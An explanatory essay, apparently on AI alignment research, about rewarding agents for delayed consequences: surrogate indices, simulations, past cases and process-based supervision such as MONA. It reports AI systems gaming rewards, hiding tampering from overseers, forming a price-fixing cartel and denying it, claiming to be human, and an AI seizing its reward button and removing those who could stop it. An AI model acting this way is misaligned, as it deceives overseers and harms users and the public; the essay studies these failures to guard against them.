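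Cotra's proposal shows that developers can base rewards on results that appear after a task ends, but only if those results appear before training ends. In a two-year training run, an edited reward could account for a crack that appeared in a bridge's first winter, but not for a collapse in its fortieth year. A company could in principle keep training one model for forty years, and the collapse would then no longer count as delayed. But the model would still receive it as a single result after forty years, with all the problems of old actions and rare events that the calculations above describe.

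A model might also respond to a reward it has not yet received. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, thinks that "reward-seekers", models that want reward for its own sake, may well respond to distant incentives, including a promise by their developers to judge past actions later with the help of superintelligent AI. The promise could change a model's behaviour without any update from the later judgement. But the model would have to work out which actions the judges will approve of, and the promise would not make it better at that. It would also be open to offers from other people. Redwood Research gives the example of a hostile country that claims it will reward the model later for helping to disempower its developers, and regards the possible defences as somewhat unreliable.

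### What an agent may learn from late punishment

Paul Christiano has warned that correcting rewards later can itself be dangerous. His example is an AI that writes code for a business. The developer could read the code and ask the AI to explain its decisions, but running it and watching what happens is often a better test. So the developer rewards the AI for how the code performs in its first hour, using error logs, measurements of computer use and reports from users. This favours code that works, but also code that hides errors, fakes measurements or suppresses complaints.

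Weeks later, the developer finds out about some of this tampering, perhaps by talking to users, and trains the AI not to do it. Christiano points out that the AI could learn not to tamper with the measurements, or it could learn not to tamper in any way that the developer would discover later. Either lesson would stop the incidents that the developer has found. An AI that learns the second lesson has acquired a long-term goal, though the developer only wanted it to do a short task.

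Training can favour models that care about long-term results even if no individual model changes its goals. Suppose 95 of 100 models care only about the first hour's measurements, while the other 5 care about results over a long period. The 95 tamper whenever it improves their score, and the developer eventually catches them. The 5 behave well as long as discovery is likely, so selection favours them. Christiano compares this to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of the general rule. The developer wanted an AI that does nothing bad, but the training examples contain only the bad behaviour that somebody noticed.

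A critic replied that businesses would notice the damage and have good reason to prevent it. Christiano agreed that dangerous tampering would almost certainly affect profits. But he thought many firms would be tempted to train the visible incidents away, the remedy he warns against. He put the chance that tampering becomes a significant problem at 40% if developers kept using roughly the same methods, and called this a wild guess.

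The bridge has a similar problem. If a developer lowered an agent's reward whenever inspectors found rust within five years, the agent might learn to protect its cables better. It might also learn to encase them in concrete, as Morandi did for other reasons, so that inspectors would see less. In that case, extending the reward from opening day to the fifth year would make the bridge look better without making it safer. Late discoveries are still useful as evidence about a model, but Christiano's warning is a reason to investigate how the model went wrong before training on the incident.

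### The reward button and the Moon

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that an agent can achieve long-term results without being trained on them. He points out that people landed on the Moon without having evolved or practised on Moon landings, using the same kind of brain that people had used for millennia. An AI that can make and carry out long plans might likewise need only a reason to pursue the goal its developer intends.

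*Reward button alignment* describes how a developer might supply that reason. The developer gives the AI a few presses of a button that it finds rewarding, so that it wants more, and then offers more presses in return for work. In one version, Byrnes gives the AI $100,000 and promises to press the button if he can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. After the withdrawal, he waits a year before pressing the button, while lawyers and accountants check for lawbreaking or other "funny business". He doesn't have to understand the AI's business decisions, only to be patient and careful about when to press.

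Byrnes calls this "a terrible plan" because a sufficiently capable AI would want to seize the button and remove anyone who might switch it off. But he argues that it could work well enough to make a great deal of money before then. If he is right, a developer doesn't need even one update from a ten-year strategy, because the billion dollars motivates an agent that already knows how to plan.

The Moon landing is limited as evidence about training because engineers could test many of the parts and steps on the way, and the landing's success was clear within days. Apollo 8 orbited the Moon in December 1968, and Apollo 10 rehearsed most of the descent in May 1969, two months before Apollo 11 landed. An AI that designs a bridge can also test parts and run calculations, but the final result doesn't arrive until long after people have begun to drive across. Byrnes treats bridge design as an exception,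 because failure there is distant and catastrophic, and a person has to judge the design itself. For most other work, he thinks people notice failure eventually. For example, a firm that hires a poor head of marketing finds that new customers stop coming.

The case of the ten-year strategy falls between those of the head of marketing and the bridge. The manufacturer will eventually notice if it is losing money, and it can then dismiss the adviser. But a decade's results depend partly on luck, so it may dismiss a good adviser or keep a poor one. Luck is a less likely explanation when a strategy meets an extreme goal, such as turning $100,000 into $1 billion, a 10,000-fold gain, but few firms want a strategy with so clear a test.

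The button also gives the developer no evidence when the decision has to be made. If the developer promises to press it after forty years, an agent that cares about the press has a reason to design a strong bridge. But the city has to decide now whether to build the bridge, and the promise is no evidence that the agent knows how to calculate the strength of a gusset plate.

### Skills carried over from short tasks

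In an exchange with Christiano, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said he expected developers to train models on tasks with quick feedback, and that those models would then apply their reasoning skills to slower tasks. He suggested that a model trained to follow a wide range of instructions might follow new ones over longer periods, just as people can understand an unfamiliar task from a verbal explanation.

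Christiano thought that a model that makes good predictions over 1, 10 and 100 minutes could plausibly also do so over 1,000. He noted that training on periods from one second to one month already spans about six orders of magnitude, and that going from a month to two years adds only about one more. By the same count, going from two years to forty adds another 1.3. He thought it realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans, and he saw a close to even chance that consequences over useful periods would be too expensive for training.

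Ngo argued that a longer task is often a different task, which would make the gap larger than it looks when counted in orders of magnitude. An AI might increase someone's knowledge over ten minutes by telling them facts, whereas doing so over a year might require new scientific research. Similarly, an engineer who checks a beam for next week's traffic calculates its strength, while one who designs it for forty years also has to consider rust, metal fatigue and what later owners may add to the deck. A language model may well have read about all of these, so it could design for them without ever receiving a reward that depended on them.

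Whether a model uses what it knows about delayed consequences depends on what training has taught it to aim at. A model that follows the spirit of its instructions and one that does whatever the instructor would rate highly may behave the same on short tasks, but they could behave differently over forty years if a design can impress the instructor and still be unsafe. Ngo thought models would more naturally learn to follow instructions, because they respond directly to what people ask and would not be good at fooling anyone for most of training. Christiano was less confident. He imagined a much easier case than the real one, in which people could judge a model's work after a week for training and after a year for testing, but cared about how it looked after a hundred years. Even then, he saw a significant chance of getting models that passed at one year and failed later.

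Carlsmith suggests training a model on problems at one level of difficulty and testing it at the next, to estimate how it would do at a third level that nobody can grade. A developer could apply the same idea to time by training a forecaster on results after a week and checking its forecasts a year out. Success would be encouraging, but only weak evidence about the fortieth year, when processes such as corrosion may matter far more than in the first. Carlsmith notes that the method also fails if the model is manipulating the evidence.

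*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes the same difficulty in AI safety research, where people often can't tell whether an answer is right. Developers who train on easier tasks must predict how the model will behave on the hard ones, because they can't evaluate its performance there directly. Ngo regards selection by trial and error over a year or more as a very weak force, since people achieve almost all their improvements through deliberate design and quick tests over days or weeks. If models do turn out to be good at year-long work, he expects the cause to be how developers designed the training, or deception by the models, rather than long-term selection.

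### Pursuing a distant goal and checking for it

An agent can therefore pursue distant goals without ever receiving a reward for distant results. People do so, and Carlsmith points out that some care about what happens trillions of years from now, although evolution has been running for only a few billion. The lack of such rewards doesn't show that an AI can't design a bridge to last a century or make a sensible ten-year plan.

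Such an agent is hard for a developer to get and hard to recognise. Suppose two agents earn the same rewards throughout training and pass the same tests afterwards, but one designs bridges that stand for a hundred years and the other designs bridges that fall in their fortieth year. The rewards can't have favoured the better agent, and the developer can't tell from the test results which one to use. The developer may be lucky and get the better agent, because general skill carried over or because its goal was simpler to learn. With outcome-based reward alone, though, the developer can't confirm this until the bridges have stood for decades.

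A developer who wants distant consequences to affect training before they occur has to rely on someone's prediction of them. In Carlsmith's version of this for the company, a supervisor rewards the model for short-term behaviour that seems likely to lead to long-term profit. If the supervisor is good enough at this and hard enough to manipulate, the model may get the most reward by actually aiming at long-term profit, just as an employee with a perceptive manager may do best by concentrating on the work. If the supervisor is less able, the model may learn to aim at the supervisor's opinion instead.

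Carlsmith expects such assessments to be noisier than a reward based on the real consequences. A supervisor might correctly judge that a plan will make the company successful in three years but miss that it will also harm people outside the company. That harm would be visible after the three years.

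## Bringing the consequence forward: proxies, simulations and past cases

Developers who can't wait forty years for a result can measure something early that tends to go with it, simulate it, or use past cases in which it has already happened, rather than rely only on a supervisor's opinion of what it will be. If any of these substitutes were reliable enough, developers could use outcome-based reward even for bridges and strategies.

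### The surrogate index

Economists face the same delay when they want to know whether a job training programme raises people's employment over many years. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction of the late result. Their method needs two sets of people. The first is an experiment in which some people get the programme and others don't, and for which only early measurements exist so far. The second is a group elsewhere, for whom researchers have both the early measurements and the late result. The method has three steps:

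1. In the second group, fit a formula that predicts the late result from the early measurements and from each person's background, such as earlier earnings.
2. Apply the formula to everyone in the experiment. The prediction for each person is that person's surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average index of the people without the programme from the average of those with it. The difference is the estimated late effect.

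In symbols, the index is

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

which is the average late result Y among people with early measurements s and background x. If the formula is a simple weighted sum of two early measurements, the estimated late effect is γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂. Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the programme's effects on the two measurements, and γ₁ and γ₂ are their weights in the formula.

The key assumption, surrogacy, is that the programme affects the late result only through the early measurements. If two people have the same early measurements and background, knowing which of them took part should not help predict the late result. The method also assumes that the experiment is fair, which random assignment ensures, and that the same early measurements predict the same late result in both groups.

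Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, 4,405 people were in the programme group and 1,040 in the control group, and nine years of records showed that GAIN had raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set that result aside, fitted the formula to data from 13,725 people at three other sites, and checked how much early data they needed to recover it. They compared the index with a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will last.

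| Quarters of early data | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then shrank, so after six quarters the naive estimate was nearly double the true figure. By then the index was within 0.3 points of the true figure, seven and a half years before the full result was available.

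Because the researchers had the late results, they could also test the assumptions. With one quarter of data, participation in GAIN was still associated with 5.2 percentage points of employment that the early measurements didn't explain, so the surrogacy assumption failed. With six quarters, the unexplained part fell to 0.4 points, which could be chance. The assumption that the two groups were comparable failed even with six quarters, although the error was small enough that the estimate was still fairly accurate. The early data alone couldn't have confirmed this. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six-quarter data were consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

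Somebody therefore has to wait for the late result at least once for each kind of action. Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a library of indices that have matched long-term results, so that they can use one to evaluate the next job programme. A developer could build such a record for a standard type of road bridge, but would have none for a new type.

### When the proxy becomes a target

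Online platforms rely on proxies because they care about results over quarters or years but usually run experiments lasting three days to three months. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected the experience of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought that a change that helps in the short run rarely does harm in the long run. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

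There are exceptions, in which an early effect later reverses. Facebook switched off some of its filters against clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The effects of price changes and aggressive charging in games can also reverse.

A proxy can also stop predicting the long-term outcome when people try to raise it. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where, in past experiments, users who were more active on day 7 were also more active on day 60. A team could then send every user a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60 as it had before, because the earlier link came from users who returned on their own. GAIN's staff were not trying to raise a surrogate index,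 but reinforcement learning on such an index would favour such tricks.

Aiming at a well-built index can still work better than aiming at a cruder measure. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to choose which customers a firm should target. After the first month, the index gave about the same estimate of the effect as actual revenue over 18 months. Targeting based directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat what the firm was already doing. But the study chose among a few marketing actions, which left much less room to game the measure than an agent has when it designs a bridge or runs a company.

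### A heart drug that improved the early measure

The best-known case of a proxy improving while the outcome got worse comes from medicine. A heart attack can leave a patient with extra heartbeats, which sometimes turn into a fatal loss of rhythm. Doctors expected drugs that suppressed the extra beats to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, gave either a drug or a placebo to heart attack patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress.

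After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs encainide and flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). That is about 48 more deaths for every 1,000 patients. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, as doctors intended, and that patients on them had heart events about as often as those on placebo but were more likely to die of them. A follow-up trial of a third drug also stopped early, in 1992, after more deaths and cardiac arrests among patients who took it.

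*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) distinguishes two ways surrogacy can fail, and CAST may have involved both. A damaged heart can cause both extra beats and death. Patients with fewer extra beats would then live longer, but removing the beats would not repair the damage. This would explain a drug that did not improve survival, but deaths rose in CAST, so the drugs almost certainly also harmed patients in some other way that counting extra beats could not detect.

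An agent rewarded for suppressing extra beats would have learned to prescribe these drugs, and more data of the same kind would have made it more confident. CAST stopped the practice because it counted deaths. Doctors still had to be careful about where the result applied. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they later extended the warning to other heart conditions that the trial had not studied.

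### Assistants trained on approval

Something similar may be happening with AI assistants. Developers commonly show raters two answers, ask which they prefer, and train the model to write more answers like the preferred one. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this works when people can judge an answer at once, as with working code, but not when users want help with relationships or hard decisions. In those cases, the answer a user wants to hear may not be the one that helps. Commercial pressure adds to the problem because companies gain when users keep talking, even if the users would be better off stopping.

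The studies that Anderson and colleagues cite suggest that the gap is real. Users readily took personal advice from assistants, but their well-being did not improve. Models that flattered people made them more dependent on the system and less inclined to act for the good of others. Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer an optional mode with rewards based on later measures, such as regret or progress towards a goal. Many of these results arrive within days or weeks, so a company could collect them before training ends if it paid for the follow-up. Relying on a proxy is therefore partly a choice here, unlike in the case of a bridge, whose condition after forty years cannot be measured early.

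### Simulated bridges

A simulation can produce a late result without the wait, provided its designer knows the rules that govern that result. For a bridge, many of the rules come from mechanics. Engineers build a structural model that divides the bridge into small pieces and calculates the forces in each. An agent could test one design against a thousand combinations of traffic, wind and flood in a day, and the developer could base a reward on how the design performs in the worst one.

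A model of the I-35W bridge would have revealed the weak gusset plates only if it included them. If it had treated every joint as perfectly strong, the design would have passed. Load ratings of real bridges commonly left out gusset plates too.

Physical tests can check a model against reality. In a load test, engineers park heavy trucks on a finished bridge and measure how far it bends. I-35W would probably have passed on opening day, since it went on to carry traffic for forty years. Laboratory tests can speed up some kinds of ageing. If 5,000 trucks cross a bridge every day, a beam goes through 73 million loadings in forty years. A machine that loads a sample beam ten times a second reaches the same number in 85 days. Rust is harder to speed up. A laboratory can spray steel with salt water, but someone still has to judge how many years outdoors a month of spraying represents. Rust and repeated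 loading also make each other worse, and a test at ten loadings a second leaves little time for rust to act.

Training can also turn a harmless error in the simulation into a dangerous one. If the simulation overstates the strength of one unusual joint, human engineers might never use that joint, but an agent rewarded for cheap designs would tend to find it and use it throughout its designs.

### Simulated businesses and real ones

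A firm's future can't be calculated from the laws of mechanics, so the designer of a simulated business has to invent the customers, suppliers and rivals. The best-known example for AI agents is *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a startup that gives agents businesses to run. The agent gets $500 and a vending machine in a simulated San Francisco, where sales depend on price, season and weather. It finds suppliers by searching the internet and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries come late, and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance after a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

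In the standings of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Both were far below the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs has estimated a good strategy would make. A developer can also account for luck by running the same simulated year repeatedly from the same starting point, whereas a real manufacturer can't repeat a decade of business.

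The score omits anything that happens after the simulated year. Andon Labs also runs a version where several agents compete on one site. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Claude Opus 4.6 arranged a price-fixing cartel there, steered its competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied having done so. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that newer models also began to coordinate prices. A real firm that fixes prices may face prosecution years later, but the balance after twelve months includes only the extra profit. Training an agent on that balance would teach it to form cartels.

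Real shops have exposed other gaps. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model called Claudius run a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) recounts that Claudius lost money at first, told people it was a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into steep discounts. Futurism reports that another Claude agent, at the Wall Street Journal, started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. These customers tested how far they could push the agent, and the designer of a simulation might not think to include such behaviour. Andon Labs used what it learned from its real machines to make the second version of the benchmark harsher. Real shops can therefore improve a simulation, but only for problems that have already come up.

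Running a larger shop for longer doesn't necessarily make the lesson clearer. In April 2026 an agent called Luna opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique, with a budget of $100,000. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna failed to schedule staff for opening day. Five months later $60,000 was left, and a visiting reporter found no other customers, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). One of the shop's clerks said it was almost as if he ran the store himself and the AI had a checklist. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that a Stockholm café run by an agent called Mona started well. The two businesses differ in city, trade and staff, and both attracted visitors who were curious about the AI, so these accounts can't show how good either agent's decisions were.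 The strategy adviser would face the same difficulty over ten years.

### Showing raters a simulated consequence

A simulation can also inform a human judgement instead of producing the reward directly. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on chatbots that advise shoppers. They were concerned that a rater who judges a conversation as soon as it ends has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and that the chatbot can influence that guess. For example, a chatbot that falsely promises an 8K television may get a better rating than one that admits the shop has none.

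In each scenario the chatbot could see a table of three products with their prices and features, while the shopper had to ask about them. The researchers trained two small language models as chatbots, and a larger one played the shopper and the rater. They collected 10,000 training comparisons for each type of task. In ordinary training, the rater compared two conversations immediately. In the alternative, called hindsight simulation, the rater first learned what the shopper had bought and whether it met the shopper's needs.

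The researchers scored the real value of each purchase. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. Training with immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed real value below zero, while training with hindsight ratings raised both.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the trained chatbots in ten shopping scenarios.

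| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought, so the immediate ratings showed almost none of the difference between them. The chatbot trained with hindsight also did better on separate tests of truthfulness, although its training had covered only shopping.

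The researchers argue that the method can work even if the AI's own model of the world produces the simulated outcome. The simulation may be wrong, but as long as it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, the chatbot gains nothing by making a product sound better than it is, which removes one reason to mislead. Accuracy was easy in the experiment because a table listed whether a television had 8K resolution, but no table lists what a factory abroad will earn in its eighth year. If the model that simulates the future overestimates how well foreign factories will do, raters will see those factories succeed and reward the adviser for recommending them. Researchers at Google DeepMind have also used simulated results to compute foresight approval, an overseer's judgement of how useful a step will be later.

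### Learning from cases that are already over

Records of past cases already contain late results, so nobody has to simulate them. A developer could give an agent the information that was available in 1965, ask it to judge the I-35W design, and reward it for predicting what happened. This can be done thousands of times within a training run. Old records also help with rare events. Suppose they cover 100,000 bridges with an average age of forty years, which is 4 million bridge-years. If 1 in 10,000 bridges collapses each year, the records contain about 400 collapses. In the previous section's calculation, comparing two designs took 235,000 bridge-years for each, so old records could be enough to compare common designs.

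The developer has to hide the outcome, as Athey and colleagues did when they set the Riverside results aside. This is difficult with a language model that has read about the Morandi bridge. It may recognise the design and recall the collapse, in which case a correct answer is not evidence of engineering judgement. Researchers call this use of later knowledge leakage. Removing the bridge's name is not enough, because the span, the river and the year may still identify it.

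A stricter remedy is to train a model only on text from before a cut-off date, set at least as far back as the consequence takes to appear. In December 2026, that means 2016 at the latest for a ten-year strategy, and 1986, before the web existed, for a bridge's fortieth year. Such a model would have far less training data, and none on newer materials or design codes, so its score might be a poor guide to the model the developer wants to use. Later information can still leak in through edits to an old web page that keeps its original date, or through the choice of test cases by someone who knows which ones became famous. Testing a current model on events after its training avoids most of these problems, but the developer again has to wait for the answers.

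Surviving records can also mislead through survivorship bias. Successful firms attract books and case studies, while many failed firms leave little behind, so an agent might learn that bold expansion usually works because it rarely reads about the firms that expansion ruined. Sigerson and colleagues describe a related gap in the records of online platforms. Teams usually end an experiment early if its effect is very large, and they are especially quick to stop one that is clearly doing harm, so the records of long experiments contain few disasters to learn from.

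Conditions also change, and the workshop's participants warned that an index learned from old notification experiments can go out of date. They added that applying it to a different kind of change could be very misleading. A manufacturer's strategy from 2016, for example, was in its fourth year when a pandemic began. An agent trained on that decade might learn to keep large stocks of parts, which would be expensive in a calmer decade.

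The main limit for the adviser is that past cases show only the results of what people did. If a firm stayed at home in 2016 and the agent would have built a factory abroad, there is no record of the profits that factory would have made. Records are also missing for a bridge that an agent would have designed differently, but an engineer can use a structural model to estimate how it would have performed. Past cases are therefore better for training an agent to forecast the results of other people's plans than for rewarding its own. A good forecaster could still help an overseer judge a new plan.

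### Which late consequences come within reach

The substitutes work best together. A structural model can predict how a bridge beam will age, early measurements on the finished bridge can check the prediction, and old bridges can reveal kinds of failure that the model's designer overlooked. The ratings below are rough judgements of how well each substitute works for particular consequences.

| Late consequence | Proxy | Simulation | Past cases |
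|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge: a part too weak for its loads | Only if someone measures that part | Good, if the model includes the part | Good for common designs |
| Bridge: metal fatigue after decades | Partial, from early cracks | Good, with laboratory tests | Good for older steels |
| Bridge: rust inside a concrete casing | Only with sensors inside | Partial | Partial, with few examples |
| Bridge: weight that later owners add | None | Only for the weights someone thinks to try | Good as a guide to typical additions |
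| Firm: demand for a new product | Good, from trial sales | Weak | Partial |
| Firm: rivals' response after several years | Weak | Weak, because the rivals are invented | Partial, if conditions are similar |
| Firm: ten-year profit due to the strategy | Weak | Weak | Weak, because luck and other causes remain |

A developer can train on much of what would happen to the bridge in its fortieth year, but someone has to decide beforehand what to measure and which parts to model. If they overlook a gusset plate, the reward won't account for it either. At the firm, the developer can reward the adviser for a product that sells in a trial, but not for the result of the whole strategy. To train the adviser on the whole strategy, the developer needs some way to judge its reasoning before the decade begins.

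## What process-based instruction is, and its strictest form

A developer who can't wait ten years to see whether a strategy works can judge an AI adviser's reasoning before a firm acts on it. The term "process-based" covers several ways of doing this, some of which still depend on long-term results.

### Four arrangements that share a name

A developer can give the agent a procedure by putting the steps in the instruction and leaving the reward unchanged. But as with the invoice program, a reward that depends only on the result can teach the agent to ignore those steps.

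In step grading, the agent also gets a reward for each step. Developers often add these grades to a reward for the final result and train on the total. A step can then become more likely because of what followed it, even if its own grade was poor.

A stricter arrangement rewards only foresight approval, and the algorithm uses each step's approval to adjust only that step. Holden Karnofsky discussed a version of this in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022).

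Ought proposed building a whole system from small tasks that a person can understand. In one of its examples, the system finds out whether iron supplements would help someone. One part might clarify the question, another search for studies, and others check whether each study is relevant, randomized and free of serious bias, before a last part summarises the studies that pass. People can demonstrate or grade each small task, and the system can also learn to split up the work, since that is a task too. Ought warns that training the whole chain on its final score would change the parts until nobody could understand them separately.

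Karnofsky's and Ought's versions differ in how much hidden thinking they allow. Steven Byrnes worked this out in a long exchange with Karnofsky and explains it in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*. In Karnofsky's version, an AI may think unseen for five hours before proposing an email, and the overseer judges only the email. The AI must have no contact with the outside world while it thinks, and training adjusts only the thinking since its previous proposal. A large part of Ought's aim is to limit thinking that nobody can inspect.

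The instructions might read like this:

| Arrangement | To the bridge designer | To the strategy adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a procedure | "Follow the design code. Calculate the loads, size every member and joint, and compare the drawings with the calculations." | "Before you recommend anything, describe three options and the evidence that would count against each." |
| Step grading | "Hand in each calculation as you finish it. You will get a score for each one and another for how the finished design does in a simulation." | "Hand in each part of your analysis. You will get a score for each one and another for this year's profit." |
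| Foresight approval only | "Propose your next step and say why. An engineer will score how useful it looks. Nothing that happens later will change the score." | "Propose your next step and say why. A director will score how useful it looks. Later profits will not change the score." |
| Small tasks | To one model: "List every joint in this drawing." To another: "Calculate the force on this plate." To a third: "Is the plate strong enough for that force?" | To one model: "Find firms like ours that built factories abroad." To another: "Explain why this one closed." To a third: "Does that reason apply to us?" |

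Even if a developer sent an agent the same text under step grading and foresight approval, the two methods would still differ in whether the training algorithm lets a later reward change the probability of an earlier step.

### Where a step's grade comes from

Some step grades come from the final result. Suppose an agent has written the first line of the sum 47 + 38 + 26, and a program has it finish the sum ten times from there. If the line reads 47 + 38 = 85, nine of the ten attempts might reach 111. If it reads 47 + 38 = 75, perhaps one does, by making a second mistake that cancels the first. The program then grades the two lines 0.9 and 0.1, although nobody has read either of them. In symbols, the grade is

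g = k / N

where N is the number of continuations and k is the number that end well.

Grading steps this way is easy in arithmetic because the trainer already has the answer. For the bridge, the agent would have to finish a half-done design ten times, contractors would have to build all ten bridges, and the trainer would have to wait forty years to grade the first beam. A developer could use a simulation instead, but the grade would be only as good as the simulation. These grades help with credit assignment because they show which step went wrong, but they don't shorten the delay.

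A grade avoids the delay only if it comes from judging the step itself. An engineer can see that a plate in a bridge is too thin without waiting to learn whether the bridge fails. That judgement still draws on results, since engineers learned much of what they know from earlier failures, but those results are already available.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) do not count several automatic methods of grading steps as foresight approval, because a grade computed from results rewards whatever produced them, which may be a trick that nobody noticed.

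### The letter and the purpose of a procedure

A city tells an agent to follow the design code because it wants a bridge that stands, and it would drop a clause that made the bridge weaker. The instruction therefore has a letter, which is the list of steps, and a purpose, which is the result the steps are meant to produce.

Following the letter of a procedure and following its purpose lead to different actions where the procedure has a gap. Suppose the procedure for I-35W had required a strength calculation for every truss member but had not mentioned gusset plates. An agent that followed the letter would have completed every required calculation and still drawn plates half as thick as necessary, while one that followed the purpose would have calculated the plates as well. But an agent free to follow the purpose might also decide that the rules about rust don't matter on this river and leave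 out the protection, so the overseer has to be able to tell helpful departures from harmful ones.

This becomes harder when the agent is far more capable than the person it serves. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer writes imagined memoirs of humans who serve ants. His concern is that a far more capable helper has options its user could never have thought of, and he mostly sets aside over-literal obedience. But several of the memoirs also show what happens to a procedure when the helper is that much more capable than its user.

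In one memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, jobs that ants can understand. They never study disease, and when an epidemic strikes, the colonies collapse. In another, they study in their spare time and identify the fungus responsible, but they don't change what they do for the ants. In a third, they may act on what they have learned if the ants would recognise the action. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they may not use an antifungal drug because no ant could understand it, and many colonies die.

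These humans follow their instructions to the letter, but Conitzer also imagines humans who pursue the purpose behind them. A council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and decides that some ants should travel at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that understood physics would have to be different creatures. Rewarding a result doesn't protect the ants either. In another memoir, humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters breed the animals on farms and release them next to the colonies.

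The gap between a strategy adviser and a board of directors may be much smaller. If the directors can follow the adviser's reasoning with some effort, their instruction can state its purpose and allow for objections: "Compare three sites for the factory, because we want to know what could go wrong abroad. If there is a better way to find out, explain it before you do anything else." An adviser that prefers a joint venture with a foreign firm can then argue for it, and the board decides. But if the directors can't understand the adviser's best reason, they must either reject it, as the ants would reject the antifungal, or take it on trust.

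### How MONA works

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned foresight approval into a training method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA. The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because the algorithm adjusts each action using only that action's reward, and the approval is non-myopic because the overseer considers the action's later consequences when giving it.

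The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and later do something the sensor would have caught.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action aᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

MONA trains it to choose the action that maximises

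r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the situation at step i, r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and E means the average over what might happen next. In MONA, r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, which replaces the sum of later rewards.

Suppose the bridge designer first chooses which loads a simulation will test, then designs a bridge that has to pass. The figures are illustrative and use a discount factor of 1.

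| Loads that the agent chooses | Overseer's grade for the choice | Later score in the simulation | Total under ordinary training | Reward for the choice under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floods, heavy trucks and a thicker deck | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Light traffic only | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours light traffic because it makes the test easier to pass, while MONA favours the harder loads because the overseer finds them slightly more useful. The overseer doesn't have to notice that the agent is making its own test easier. But if the overseer rated both choices 0.9, MONA would favour neither.

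The developer implements this in the policy gradient by splitting each attempt into one-step episodes and adding the approval to each step's reward. This shortens what Carlsmith calls the "incentivized episode" to a single step.

The researchers also prove that MONA limits what the agent has an incentive to control. They draw the training as a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. The agent has a control incentive on something if a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the action. Under ordinary training, such paths run through every later situation to every later reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, later rewards don't count for the present action, so the agent has an incentive to control only the present situation, the immediate reward and the approval.

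The agent therefore still has a reason to get the overseer to rate the current step highly, whether honestly or dishonestly. The result also covers only the incentives that training creates, and an agent may still hack by accident or because of something it learned earlier.

They also show that if the approval equals the reward a human expert would go on to earn from that point, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert. The MONA agent normally earns less than an agent with perfect ordinary training, because it doesn't learn plans whose value the overseer can't see.

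### An agent that writes its own tests

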